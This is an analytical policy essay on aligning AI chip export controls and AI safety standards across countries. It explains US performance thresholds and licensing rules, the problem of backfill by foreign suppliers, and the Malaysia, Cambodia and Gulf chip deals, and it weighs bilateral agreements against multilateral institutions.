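# Coordinating AI Chip Export Controls and Safety Standards: Bilateral Agreements or Multilateral Institutions

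## What governments are trying to align

An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology leave a country or change hands abroad. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI systems, mainly to keep those chips out of China. Over the same years governments have begun to write AI safety standards, which set out shared methods or requirements for testing, documenting or limiting a system's risks.

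Export controls and safety standards both depend on what other governments do. A chip that one country refuses to sell may be on sale in another, and a developer that faces a safety rule at home may compete with one abroad that faces none. Governments can try to align their rules through bilateral agreements, multilateral institutions, or something in between. Comparing these routes requires knowing what would have to match, which for chips is fairly technical.

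### Licences and control lists

An American firm that wants to sell AI chips overseas first checks the Commerce Control List, the official US list of items that need an export licence. The entry for AI chips sets technical thresholds. If the chip meets them, the firm checks whether the licence requirement covers the destination. A chip that falls outside the list can still need a licence because of who is buying it or why. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes list-based controls from end-user controls, which apply to named companies such as Huawei, and from end-use controls, which apply to a purpose such as making advanced chips.

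The firm then applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, where officials start from a published review policy. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the AI chip rules, set a presumption of denial for most applications to send such chips to China. A year later the bureau extended the licence requirement to more than forty destinations. It kept the presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and adopted a presumption of approval for places such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, unless the buyer's parent company was based in an embargoed country. A third policy, case-by-case review, falls between these two and has no default answer.

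The obligation also applies after the first sale. US rules cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so a foreign distributor may need US permission to resell chips it bought lawfully.

### How the United States defines an advanced chip

The 2022 rule created list entry 3A090, which covered only chips that met two thresholds, one for arithmetic speed and one for communication with other chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the communication threshold as 600 gigabytes per second or more, in both directions combined, to and from chips other than volatile memory. A designer could therefore stay outside the entry by slowing a chip's links and leaving its arithmetic speed almost unchanged. American designers continued to supply Chinese customers with slightly weaker chips, which, as CSIS recounts, the bureau judged to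 offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". One was NVIDIA's H800, which remained legal to sell to China until October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. The bureau dropped the communication test, kept the 2022 threshold for arithmetic speed and added a second measure, performance density, as the legal summary in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* explains. It also created a lower tier. Export Compliance Daily quoted the bureau's reason: chips below the 2022 parameters were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The thresholds are these:

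| Part of entry 3A090 | Total Processing Performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier, first test | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper tier, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower tier, first test | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower tier, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip is controlled if it meets the criteria in any one row. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt from both tiers if they score below 4,800, so many gaming chips are not controlled.

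The formulas appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints the entry in full:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure on a manufacturer's data sheet. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work at different numerical precision on one scale. For example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs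 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

The H100, which NVIDIA announced in 2022 and which became the standard chip for training large models, shows how the calculation goes. NVIDIA's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the SXM version, the one for large servers. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that saves work by skipping zeros in the data, and the control list counts only dense calculations. A footnote on the data sheet says that the figure halves without sparsity. So:

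3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits, the dense speed is half as high and the bit length is twice as great, so the score is the same. At 64 bits, the chip performs 67 trillion operations per second, for a score of only 4,288. The highest score across precisions counts, so the H100's TPP is 15,832, about 3.3 times the upper threshold.

Calculating density requires the area of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. NVIDIA's white paper on the chip's architecture lists the area as 814 square millimetres.

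15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

That is also more than three times the threshold of 5.92. The memory stacked beside the processor is not counted, because "applicable die area" covers only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern manufacturing processes. A designer therefore cannot lower the density figure by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

The density test is redundant for a chip as powerful as the H100. Its purpose is to catch smaller chips. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 on a 400-square-millimetre die would reach only half the main threshold of 4,800, but a buyer could connect two to meet it. Because the chip's density would be 6.0, the second test would put it in the upper tier anyway. The law firm Baker McKenzie said the 2023 changes aimed to stop buyers from assembling many small data-centre chips into the equivalent of one restricted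 chip.

TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak rather than its speed on real work. It also leaves out how fast the chip can reach its memory, which the bureau has since limited separately. But anyone can compute TPP from published figures, which matters if several governments are to apply the same rule, and the EU's control list now uses it as well. TPP has also remained in use as American policy has changed. The bureau's latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out, rescinded a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025. Entry 3A090 remained the basis of the controls. The new rule also applies TPP to whole data centres. Exporters need a licence to send listed chips to any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries remote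 use of more than 12 million TPP in total, a threshold that 758 H100s exceed at 15,832 TPP each.

### Who holds the hard-to-replace steps

Although the US government can write this definition alone, no single country makes such a chip. NVIDIA designs the H100 in the United States, and TSMC fabricates it in Taiwan. South Korean firms such as SK hynix lead in the high-bandwidth memory it uses. The finest circuit patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, supplies the latest generation. Japan's Tokyo Electron and American toolmakers make other tools that chip factories cannot easily get elsewhere. CSIS cites an Accenture estimate that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its final customer.

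One country's export controls depend on other countries in two ways. Some foreign products can replace American ones, so if a Japanese firm makes an equivalent tool, a US ban just moves the order to Japan. Other foreign products have no American counterpart. A ban on US lithography tools would not cover ASML's best machines, and a buyer who can get those machines can try to build the chips it can no longer import. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, concludes that Washington cannot substantially slow China's progress without the allies that produce memory chips and manufacturing equipment.

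The United States can control foreign-made goods without other governments' consent. The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to these goods if their makers used US technology or software, or equipment derived from either. The 2022 rule added two versions, for advanced computing and for supercomputers, and widened a third that covered 28 Chinese organisations already under restriction. In 2023 the bureau applied the computing version worldwide to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country, to stop Chinese firms from buying through foreign subsidiaries. By December 2024 the controls on chipmaking equipment covered foreign machines containing any US-origin chip, and the definition of US origin was so broad that, in CSIS's reading, it included effectively every chip in the world.

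Soon after the first controls, former US trade official Emily Kilcrease argued in War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* that Washington needs agreements despite the long reach of the foreign direct product rule. American control of key technologies will weaken with time, she wrote, and foreign governments regard extraterritorial rules as coercion. An American agency enforcing the rule alone would also have to follow the whole global supply chain, whereas partners with their own rules would contribute investigators. She proposed exempting countries that adopt similar controls, as the United States had done for 37 countries in its 2022 restrictions on Russia. The rule can thus substitute for an agreement for a while, and the prospect of an exemption gives other governments a reason to sign one.

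### Backfill

The problem with substitutes is called backfill, which means sales by a foreign supplier that replace those another country has banned its exporters from making. A hypothetical example shows how much backfill matters. A buyer gets 100 equally good AI chips a year from three countries: 60 from country A, 25 from B and 15 from C. Country A then bans its sales.

| What the suppliers do | Chips the buyer still gets | Buyer's loss |
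|---|---|---|
| A bans sales; B and C sell what they sold before | 40 | 60 |
| A bans sales; B and C together sell 45 more | 85 | 15 |
| A bans sales; B and C together sell 60 more | 100 | 0 |
| A and B ban sales; C sells 20 more | 35 | 65 |

The loss equals the banned sales multiplied by the share that nobody replaces. In the third row, the ban only moves A's customers to its competitors. The fourth row shows why B's participation matters more than its 25 chips suggest, since B stops its own sales and also stops replacing A's. But B may hesitate to join, because A's ban has made the buyer's market more valuable to B's firms.

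Backfill tends to be small at first and to grow, because new factories take years to build and a replacement chip with half the performance replaces only about half a chip. Where a supplier has no rival, as with ASML's most advanced machines, backfill takes a long time to appear. The buyer's own industry may also fill the gap, and no agreement among foreign suppliers can stop it from trying, although controls on chipmaking equipment can slow it. During the consultation on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and intended to keep its own as focused as possible. That reply addresses the complaint about excessive breadth better than the one about backfill, since even a narrow ban fails if the product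 has good substitutes.

### Three degrees of alignment

When two governments say they have aligned their chip controls, they may mean that they share a control list, reach the same licensing decisions, or enforce their rules equally well. They can do any one of these without the others.

The list of controlled items is the most visible part of what governments are trying to align. In 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for chipmaking equipment that it had not controlled before, and Japan did the same for 23 types of equipment. Neither government had to copy the American rules exactly. Kilcrease argued in War on the Rocks that each partner should concentrate on the technologies that its own firms dominate, and that Washington should prefer a deal with gaps to no deal. This seems right for tools with a single supplier, but thresholds do need to match for products with close substitutes,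 because buyers can use any difference between two lists to buy from the country with looser controls.

A control list determines which goods need a license, but a government can change how it decides applications without changing the list, as the United States did in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 3,350, is under both limits, although its TPP is more than three times the level at which a chip enters the list. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers and that an independent US laboratory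 will test the chips. A foreign government that had copied the American list in 2023 and kept refusing every application would then have had the same list as the United States but a stricter policy. Park names this sort of uncertainty, over whether NVIDIA may sell to China chips designed for that market, among the things that make allied cooperation hard to sustain.

Enforcement comes last and is the hardest to observe from outside. Its main target is diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a buyer or use that its licence does not allow. Two countries with identical lists and policies will get different results if one has trained inspectors and the other collects forms without checking them. CSIS found that most allies have the legal power to put chips and equipment on national lists outside the multilateral regimes, so it treated enforcement capacity and political will as separate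 explanations for their lag behind Washington. However, part of the gap is legal. EU countries have no counterpart to the US list of restricted companies and must use sanctions powers to act against a particular firm, while Japan's list covers only organisations involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

### Two things called safety standards

"Safety standard" is a looser term than "export control" and can mean either a test method or a legal requirement. A test method is an agreed way to measure, for example, how much a model helps someone trying to break into a computer network, using the same tasks, number of attempts and scoring. It does not itself require anyone to use it. Government AI testing institutes work largely on standards of this kind. With a legal requirement, a state obliges developers to run tests, publish documentation, report accidents or withhold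 a model that fails.

Countries can align their tests without aligning their legal requirements, or the reverse. Two governments might use the same test, but one might ban any model that scores above a limit while the other asks the developer only to publish the score. Or two countries might both require "adequate testing" but accept different tests as proof, so a developer has to test the same model twice.

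Chip controls and safety standards also differ in which countries need to take part. A chip control is meant to keep chips from a particular buyer, so the coalition behind it needs the countries that could supply that buyer and those through which chips might reach it. Other members add little, and admitting the buyer would defeat the purpose. A test method usually becomes more useful with each government that adopts it, since more results become comparable and fewer developers have to repeat their tests. This applies to rival governments too. A dangerous model can do harm far from the country that built it, so American officials have some reason to want Chinese developers to test well.

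The contrast is weaker for legal requirements, which cost developers money. A country with lax rules may attract the business that strict ones drive away, much as country B picked up A's customers. But the strict countries still want the lax one to join them, whereas no supplier wants the excluded chip buyer in the coalition. Governments also limit who sees some test methods, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information they would rather not circulate.

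### Four kinds of action

Unilateral action involves one government acting alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the chip control it imposed in October 2022 unilateral. Bilateral action rests on an arrangement, binding or not, between two governments. Park's example is the United States persuading Japan in 2023 to restrict exports of key chipmaking equipment. Plurilateral action involves a limited set of governments chosen for what they produce or share, such as the reported deal on chipmaking equipment among the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Multilateral action goes through a standing body with broad membership whose rules apply to all members. The usual example in this field is the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary regime through which participating states agree common control lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods.

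Some events fit more than one label. Japan's equipment controls are described above both as the product of American persuasion and as part of a three-country deal, and both descriptions are fair. A measure can also change from one kind to another. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its 2022 chip control, it promised to replace that control with a multilateral one if a relevant regime adopted controls on the same technology.

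## The case for bilateral deals

A government that wants others to copy its chip controls can begin by negotiating with the most important country alone. Only two governments have to agree, so no third government can block or weaken the deal. They can fit the terms to what the partner makes, what its law allows and what it fears losing. They can also keep the terms private, which helps a partner that expects China to retaliate. The Dutch and Japanese governments, for instance, presented their 2023 equipment controls as national measures. A large country can also offer chips or lower tariffs in exchange for cooperation when persuasion alone would fail.

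### Who makes the case

US trade officials make this case for trade policy in general. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, argued in the New York Times in August 2025 that tariffs and country-by-country deals were achieving what years of talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO) had not achieved. The administration then applied this approach to export controls, as in its agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia.

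Others apply the argument to AI rules. In *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, the lawyers Shweta Kushe and Shivangi Mugdha (2025) argue that the WTO has only a limited mandate over digital services, and that its work on e-commerce has stalled because a single member can block a smaller group's progress. They think a global AI treaty is unlikely because the United States, the EU and China regulate on such different principles. They therefore call trade agreements "the only viable mechanism" for harmonising AI rules at present, but hope these will lay the groundwork for a multilateral framework. Leicht is equally pessimistic about institutions in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, citing AI summits that fell short and a paralysed G7.

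Kushe and Mugdha propose clauses under which partners would warn each other before introducing export controls on AI chips, except in urgent national security cases, and would report AI safety incidents that might cross borders. A standing committee could update technical annexes, so the parties would not have to renegotiate a treaty whenever the technology changed.

Existing trade agreements do little of this. Kushe and Mugdha count 18 that deal with AI to some extent, mostly through promises to make an effort. The first with an article devoted to AI was a 2020 agreement between Australia and Singapore. *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* (Khorana and Mahate, 2026) examines 16 agreements with provisions relevant to AI, involving 50 countries. In 2023 Brookings, a Washington think tank, pointed to the trade agreement between New Zealand and Britain, which includes commitments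 to cooperate on AI. *How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety*, by the UN trade specialists Sutthivana, Anukoonwattaka and Duval, calls such agreements a promising avenue. That seems fair about their potential, but a promise to cooperate on AI doesn't change either country's rules.

### What a common agreement saves and what it wastes

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* (2014), by the political scientists Alexander Thompson and Daniel Verdier, models when separate deals work better than a common one. In the model, one country, the founder, offers others an incentive to change their behaviour. The change is harder for some countries than for others, so they need different incentives. A purely multilateral agreement offers everyone the same terms, which have to be generous enough for the most reluctant member. Every other member gets more than it needed,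 and this excess is called the member surplus. Separate agreements can give each country just enough, but the founder then bears the transaction costs of negotiating, monitoring and maintaining every one of them.

Suppose the founder wants *n* partners, the most reluctant of which needs an incentive of *p*max, and each agreement costs *t* to make and maintain. The founder then pays:

One uniform agreement: *n* × *p*max + *t*

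Separate agreements: the sum of what each partner needs + *n* × *t*

Separate agreements are cheaper if the member surplus is greater than (*n* − 1) × *t*, the extra transaction costs.

For example, imagine nine partners that need incentives of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10, or 30 in total. A uniform offer must be 10 each, or 90 in total, so the member surplus is 60. The founder can also combine the two methods by offering a uniform deal to the partners that need least and separate deals to the rest.

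| Design | Total cost if *t* = 2 | Total cost if *t* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine separate deals | 48 | 120 |
| One uniform deal for all nine | 92 | 100 |
| Uniform deal for five, separate deals for four | 43 | 83 |
| Uniform deal for seven, separate deals for two | 50 | 74 |

When transaction costs are low, nine separate deals cost about half as much in total as a uniform one. When transaction costs are high, the uniform deal costs less than the separate deals. In both columns, a mixture of the two has the lowest total cost, and the uniform part of it grows as transaction costs rise. Verdier had earlier described the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a similar mixture, in which countries with low compliance costs join on the terms of the treaty alone and others join because of bilateral threats and bribes.

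The founder can also leave a country out. If *t* is 2, dropping the most reluctant partner from the cheapest design saves 12, so leaving it out makes sense unless its participation is worth more than that. It often is with chip controls, because the country with the most to lose may be the one whose firms dominate the market, as Dutch firms do in lithography. A coalition without that country would achieve little.

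Transaction costs depend on how many agreements a regime needs. Ten countries form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), so they need 45 agreements if every pair signs, but only nine if one country acts as a hub and the others each sign with it. For 100 countries, the figures are 4,950 and 99. Thompson and Verdier cite the 4,950 to show how much a multilateral negotiation can save, but their formal model has a single founder, which would need only 99 agreements. Chip controls suit a hub because Japan and the Netherlands can both stop selling a tool to China without a treaty between them, as long as each has an understanding with Washington. Each will still want to know what the other has promised.

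Thompson and Verdier tested their reasoning on four existing regimes, two of which are useful comparisons for chip controls. Foreign investment rests on more than 2,700 bilateral treaties. The cost of protecting investors varies widely between countries, and countries' policies affect one another, so the member surplus is large. Transaction costs are low, partly because investors notice at once when a government seizes their factory, and they complain. Human rights rest mainly on multilateral treaties. Compliance costs vary there too, but one country's abuses have only modest effects on others, and the founders have been unwilling to offer much to prevent them.

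Chip controls resemble investment in the first respect. Compliance costs range from almost nothing, for a country without a chip industry, to billions of dollars, and backfill by one supplier undermines the controls of all the others. Both facts favour bilateral deals. But when a chip goes to a forbidden buyer, nobody involved has an interest in complaining, so monitoring costs much more than it does for investment. The model predicts a mixture of bilateral and multilateral agreements when transaction costs are high and the member surplus is large, as they are here. It gives less support to bilateral deals on AI test methods, because most governments can adopt these methods at little cost, which leaves little surplus to save.

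The model also assumes that the founder knows what each partner needs. If the founder does not, all nine partners in the example have reason to claim that they need 10. Separate deals then cost 90 + 9*t*, and a uniform deal costs 90 + *t*. Thompson and Verdier conclude that bilateralism fails under these conditions. This is a serious problem for chip diplomacy, because a government usually knows its own companies and parliament better than Washington does, and it gains by exaggerating their resistance.

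### Paying in another currency

Issue linkage means combining separate subjects in one deal. Suppose that matching US chip controls would cost a partner 5 in lost sales and be worth 8 to the United States. The partner would refuse a deal on chip controls alone. But if the United States also offers a tariff cut that is worth 7 to the partner and costs the United States 2, the partner gains 2 overall and the United States gains 6.

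A body that deals only with control lists cannot make this trade, since tariffs are not on its agenda. This gives bilateral deals an advantage over the Wassenaar Arrangement, but less of one over multilateral negotiation in general. Thompson and Verdier count linkage among the strengths of large negotiations, where more subjects are open at once and an offer is more likely to be accepted. Bilateral talks do add privacy, because a founder that compensates its partners separately does not have to justify to one what it gave another.

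Whether a partner gains from a deal also depends on the baseline. If Washington raises a tariff and then offers to lower it, the partner may accept and still be worse off than it was before the increase. Malaysia and Cambodia negotiated in roughly that position in 2025, after President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world in April.

### What Malaysia and Cambodia signed

Malaysia and Cambodia each signed a trade agreement with the United States in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (White House, 2025) and the *Cambodia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (reproduced by the World Trade Institute) each have a three-article section on economic and national security.

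Under Article 5.1, if the United States restricts imports from a third country to protect its economic or national security and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia has to adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one. A US tariff on Chinese servers, for example, could oblige Malaysia to restrict them too. Cambodia has to take only "similar measures", and only in a way that does not infringe its sovereign interests.

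Article 5.2 contains the promise on export controls. Malaysia agrees to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", through its own regulatory process. Cambodia agrees to align with relevant US controls case by case, when the United States asks. Both must also ensure that their companies do not "backfill or undermine" the controls.

The Malaysian promise is broad but unclear. "In force" could refer to the controls in place at signing or to whatever controls exist later. The article also does not distinguish the control list from the policy for deciding applications. When Washington relaxed its policy on chip sales to China three months later, a Malaysian official could have read the clause as requiring the same change, permitting it or having no bearing on it.

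In the same article, both countries agree to cooperate in restricting their nationals' dealings with parties on the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted companies and on the Treasury's sanctions lists. This could be more useful than a matching list of goods, because it gives Washington a way to act against a named buyer in a country that may have no list of restricted buyers of its own. But the wording is softer than the wording on export controls. The parties are to cooperate "with a view to" restrictions, and Malaysia's commitment is subject to its domestic law.

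Article 5.3 covers defence trade, the evasion of US duties, and the partner's agreements with other countries. If Malaysia makes a trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" and consultations fail, Washington may terminate its agreement with Malaysia and restore the tariff announced in April 2025. Washington may terminate its agreement with Cambodia if it considers that a new agreement undermines the existing one or materially threatens economic or national security. Either party to either agreement may also withdraw for any reason.

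| Provision | Malaysia | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
| Matching US import restrictions | Equivalent effect, or an agreed timetable | Similar measures, subject to sovereign interests |
| Matching US export controls | All unilateral controls in force | Relevant controls, case by case, on request |
| Restricting parties on US lists | Cooperation, subject to domestic law | Cooperation, for listed parties from third countries |
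| Foreign investment | Explore a mechanism for reviewing it | Share information about it on request |
| Notice for ordinary termination | 180 days | Six months |

In return, the United States accepted very little that binds it. The law firm Baker Botts reads each agreement as placing one firm obligation on the United States, which is to apply a revised tariff rate. The Malaysian agreement weakens even that by allowing either party to impose additional tariffs to protect its economic or national security. Neither agreement provides for dispute settlement. A party that believes the other has broken the terms may act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". Baker Botts also warned, two days after the signing, that the main US undertaking would lose its basis if the Supreme Court ruled that the president had no authority to impose the tariffs.

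The agreements are a striking illustration of US bargaining power. In a single negotiation, Washington obtained Malaysia's written promise to match all unilateral US controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement contains no comparable commitment. The agreements are weaker evidence of alignment, because Malaysia still had to turn the promise into licensing rules and enforce them.

### Rewards

Under both agreements, if the United States determines that its partner is cooperating on shared security issues, it "may take such cooperation into account" in administering its export controls. The word "may" leaves the decision to reward cooperation entirely to Washington. The two partner countries have since had different experiences.

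Cambodia's position under US export controls improved. In 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened controls on the country, citing Chinese military influence, corruption and human rights abuses, and placed it in the group of countries under a US arms embargo. Officials reviewed license applications for dual-use exports to that group, including advanced AI chips, with a presumption of denial, according to Geopolitechs' *Cambodia being removed from EAR Group D:5 and the Geopolitics in it*. The White House announced the end of the embargo on the day the two countries signed the trade agreement. The bureau completed the change on 3 February 2026 with its *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026). Cambodia remains in a separate group of national security concern, and restrictions on military uses and users still apply.

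The timing makes this look like a reward for the trade agreement, but the bureau's notice attributes the decision to Cambodia's pursuit of peace and security, including renewed defence cooperation with the United States and work against transnational crime. That explanation is plausible because Cambodia and Thailand had signed a peace declaration in Trump's presence on the same day. Cambodia was certainly rewarded for moving closer to Washington, but it is impossible to tell how much of the reward was for export controls.

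Malaysia promised more, but its promise of alignment did not exempt it from later, tighter rules. The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties, according to Holland & Knight. CBS News, in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, linked the rule to fears that Chinese users were renting chips in Southeast Asian data centres. A government considering a similar clause would have reason to ask for a firmer benefit in return.

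### Chips for the Gulf

In its deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, Washington offered access to chips as an incentive. It had previously blocked large sales to the Gulf for fear that the chips would reach China. In May 2025 it agreed on a framework for AI cooperation with the UAE, and later an AI partnership with Saudi Arabia. In November 2025, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department authorised G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips.

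The approvals required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not spell out. A Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, said the underlying bilateral agreements included terms against diversion, but its sources would not describe the conditions on the chips. Some commitments were already public. G42 had promised to divest from Huawei, and Humain had promised not to buy Huawei equipment. The Middle East Institute, in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), recommended a clear roadmap for Gulf exports and raised the idea of publicising the requirements. While the conditions remain confidential, third countries cannot copy them and outsiders cannot check whether anyone is meeting them.

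The UAE has since gained much freer access to advanced chips. A rule published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) took effect on 10 July 2026. It lets the Emirati government and approved companies receive the chips without a licence, which all other buyers in the country still need. The approved companies include G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. The two Emirati companies must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval. The November 2026 rule kept the exception for approved entities.

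Saudi Arabia has no such status. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* noted that the UAE was the only Middle Eastern country with it. Humain was still expanding in October 2026, when The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported a plan that included 50 megawatts of capacity for an unnamed American customer. But the plan depended on US export approvals. Qatar then received its own terms on 23 November 2026, when Washington approved 300,000 chips, as Wilkins reported in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined*. Up to 200,000 of them will go to American-owned data centres in Qatar and the rest to the state-owned company QAI.

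These deals are good evidence that Washington can fit terms to each partner, down to individual companies, but weaker evidence that offering chips leads partners to improve their export controls. The July rule cites the UAE's system of trade controls and its cooperation with a US export control officer stationed there, but also Emirati help in the war against Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, described the new status chiefly as a reward for fighting alongside the United States. It also noted that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser, who controls G42, had joined in a $500 million investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

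When a single reward covers so many things, outsiders cannot tell what Washington received for the chips, and the partner may not know which obligation it must meet to keep receiving them. Partners also compare their terms. Emirati officials lobbying for the new status pointed to the treatment India had received after it became a major defence partner in 2016. If each new partner can demand what the last one got, separate deals begin to recreate the member surplus they were supposed to avoid.

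### Technology agreements with allies

The United States has used looser agreements with richer allies. In autumn 2025 it signed memoranda called Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea. They are not legally binding and cover several technologies, including AI and quantum computing. Under each deal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, is to work with the partner's AI institute on subjects such as how to measure what a model can do.

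Bilateral agreements suit this work because two institutes can exchange staff and unpublished test results more easily than twenty can, particularly where the tests touch on weapons. But the memoranda do not require either side to adopt a test or to make developers pass it. The American institute also has separate memoranda with three partners. If it develops one method with London and another with Tokyo, a developer in Seoul may still have to satisfy both.

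### Many deals, one template

That possibility is an example of a more general objection, that many separate deals produce many different rules. An exporter operating in ten countries could face ten definitions of a controlled chip and ten views of which buyers are acceptable. Defenders of bilateral deals can reply that a hub country can offer every partner the same draft and negotiate only the exceptions.

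Separate bilateral deals can follow a common structure, as investment treaties do. Thompson and Verdier note that most countries that export capital begin from a model text, so virtually all the treaties have the same general structure. The Malaysian and Cambodian agreements plainly share a draft too, since their security articles have the same numbers and order and many of the same sentences. Both agreements also refer to American lists instead of copying them, so when the Bureau of Industry and Security adds a company to the Entity List, Malaysia's and Cambodia's commitments can extend to that company without a new negotiation.

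The main attraction of separate deals is the freedom to vary terms, but each variation reduces the uniformity that the template provides. Malaysia accepted "all" US controls and Cambodia only "relevant" ones, so a chip could be controlled in Malaysia but not in Cambodia until Washington made a request. The loss of uniformity matters most for chips that a trader can route through either country.

The hub also writes the draft and negotiates with its partners one at a time. Thompson and Verdier observe that developing countries resist pressure better when they negotiate as a group. This helps explain why a strong country might prefer separate talks and why its partners might not.

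The reply is weakest if there is more than one hub. China and the EU have their own trade networks, and a country that signed two templates could end up promising one hub to make a sale and the other to refuse it. American negotiators evidently foresaw this, because besides their termination clauses, both agreements require the partner to consult Washington before it enters a digital trade agreement with another country that jeopardises essential US interests.

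## The case for multilateral institutions

Members of a multilateral institution share one control list, which avoids conflicting templates among them and leaves traders no looser member list to exploit. Malaysia, which promised to match US controls without gaining any say in them, would have a voice in a common list. The list would also bind the countries that wrote it, so American exporters would have to follow it too.

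Members can also tell each other which licences they have refused. Suppose a front company applies to five countries in turn, and each licensing office has a 50 per cent chance of spotting the deception. If the offices do not share their refusals, the company has a 97 per cent chance of getting a licence somewhere (1 − 0.5⁵). If the first office to refuse warns the others and they refuse too, the company must fool the first office it tries, so its chance falls to 50 per cent. Bilateral deals with a hub can do the same only if the hub passes on every refusal.

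Repeated contact brings a further benefit that is harder to measure. Officials who meet every week learn how their counterparts interpret technical rules and whom to call about a suspicious order.

### Uneven gains and credible promises

The political scientist John Ruggie, writing in the early 1990s, defined multilateralism by its use of general principles, which apply to members whatever their interests in a particular case. Such rules will sometimes do a member more harm than good. Members accept uneven gains in the short term because they expect a rough balance over time. Ruggie called this diffuse reciprocity, a term he borrowed from Robert Keohane.

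Suppose a new control on lithography machines costs the Netherlands 8 in lost sales and is worth 3 to it in security. In a bilateral negotiation, the Dutch would want at least 5 in return soon. In an institution, they might accept the loss because they expect Japan to bear the next loss, on a product that Japanese firms dominate, and the United States the one after that. The argument is weaker if the losses keep falling on the same country. A few firms control the steps in chipmaking that are hard to replace, so Dutch ministers could reasonably doubt that they would ever get their turn to gain.

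Keohane argues in *After Hegemony* (1984) that governments with a common interest often fail to cooperate because negotiating is difficult and they cannot tell whether others are keeping their promises. An institution reduces both problems by giving members a place to negotiate, a shared definition of a breach and regular reports on what each of them is doing. A government that cheats is then more likely to lose its reputation.

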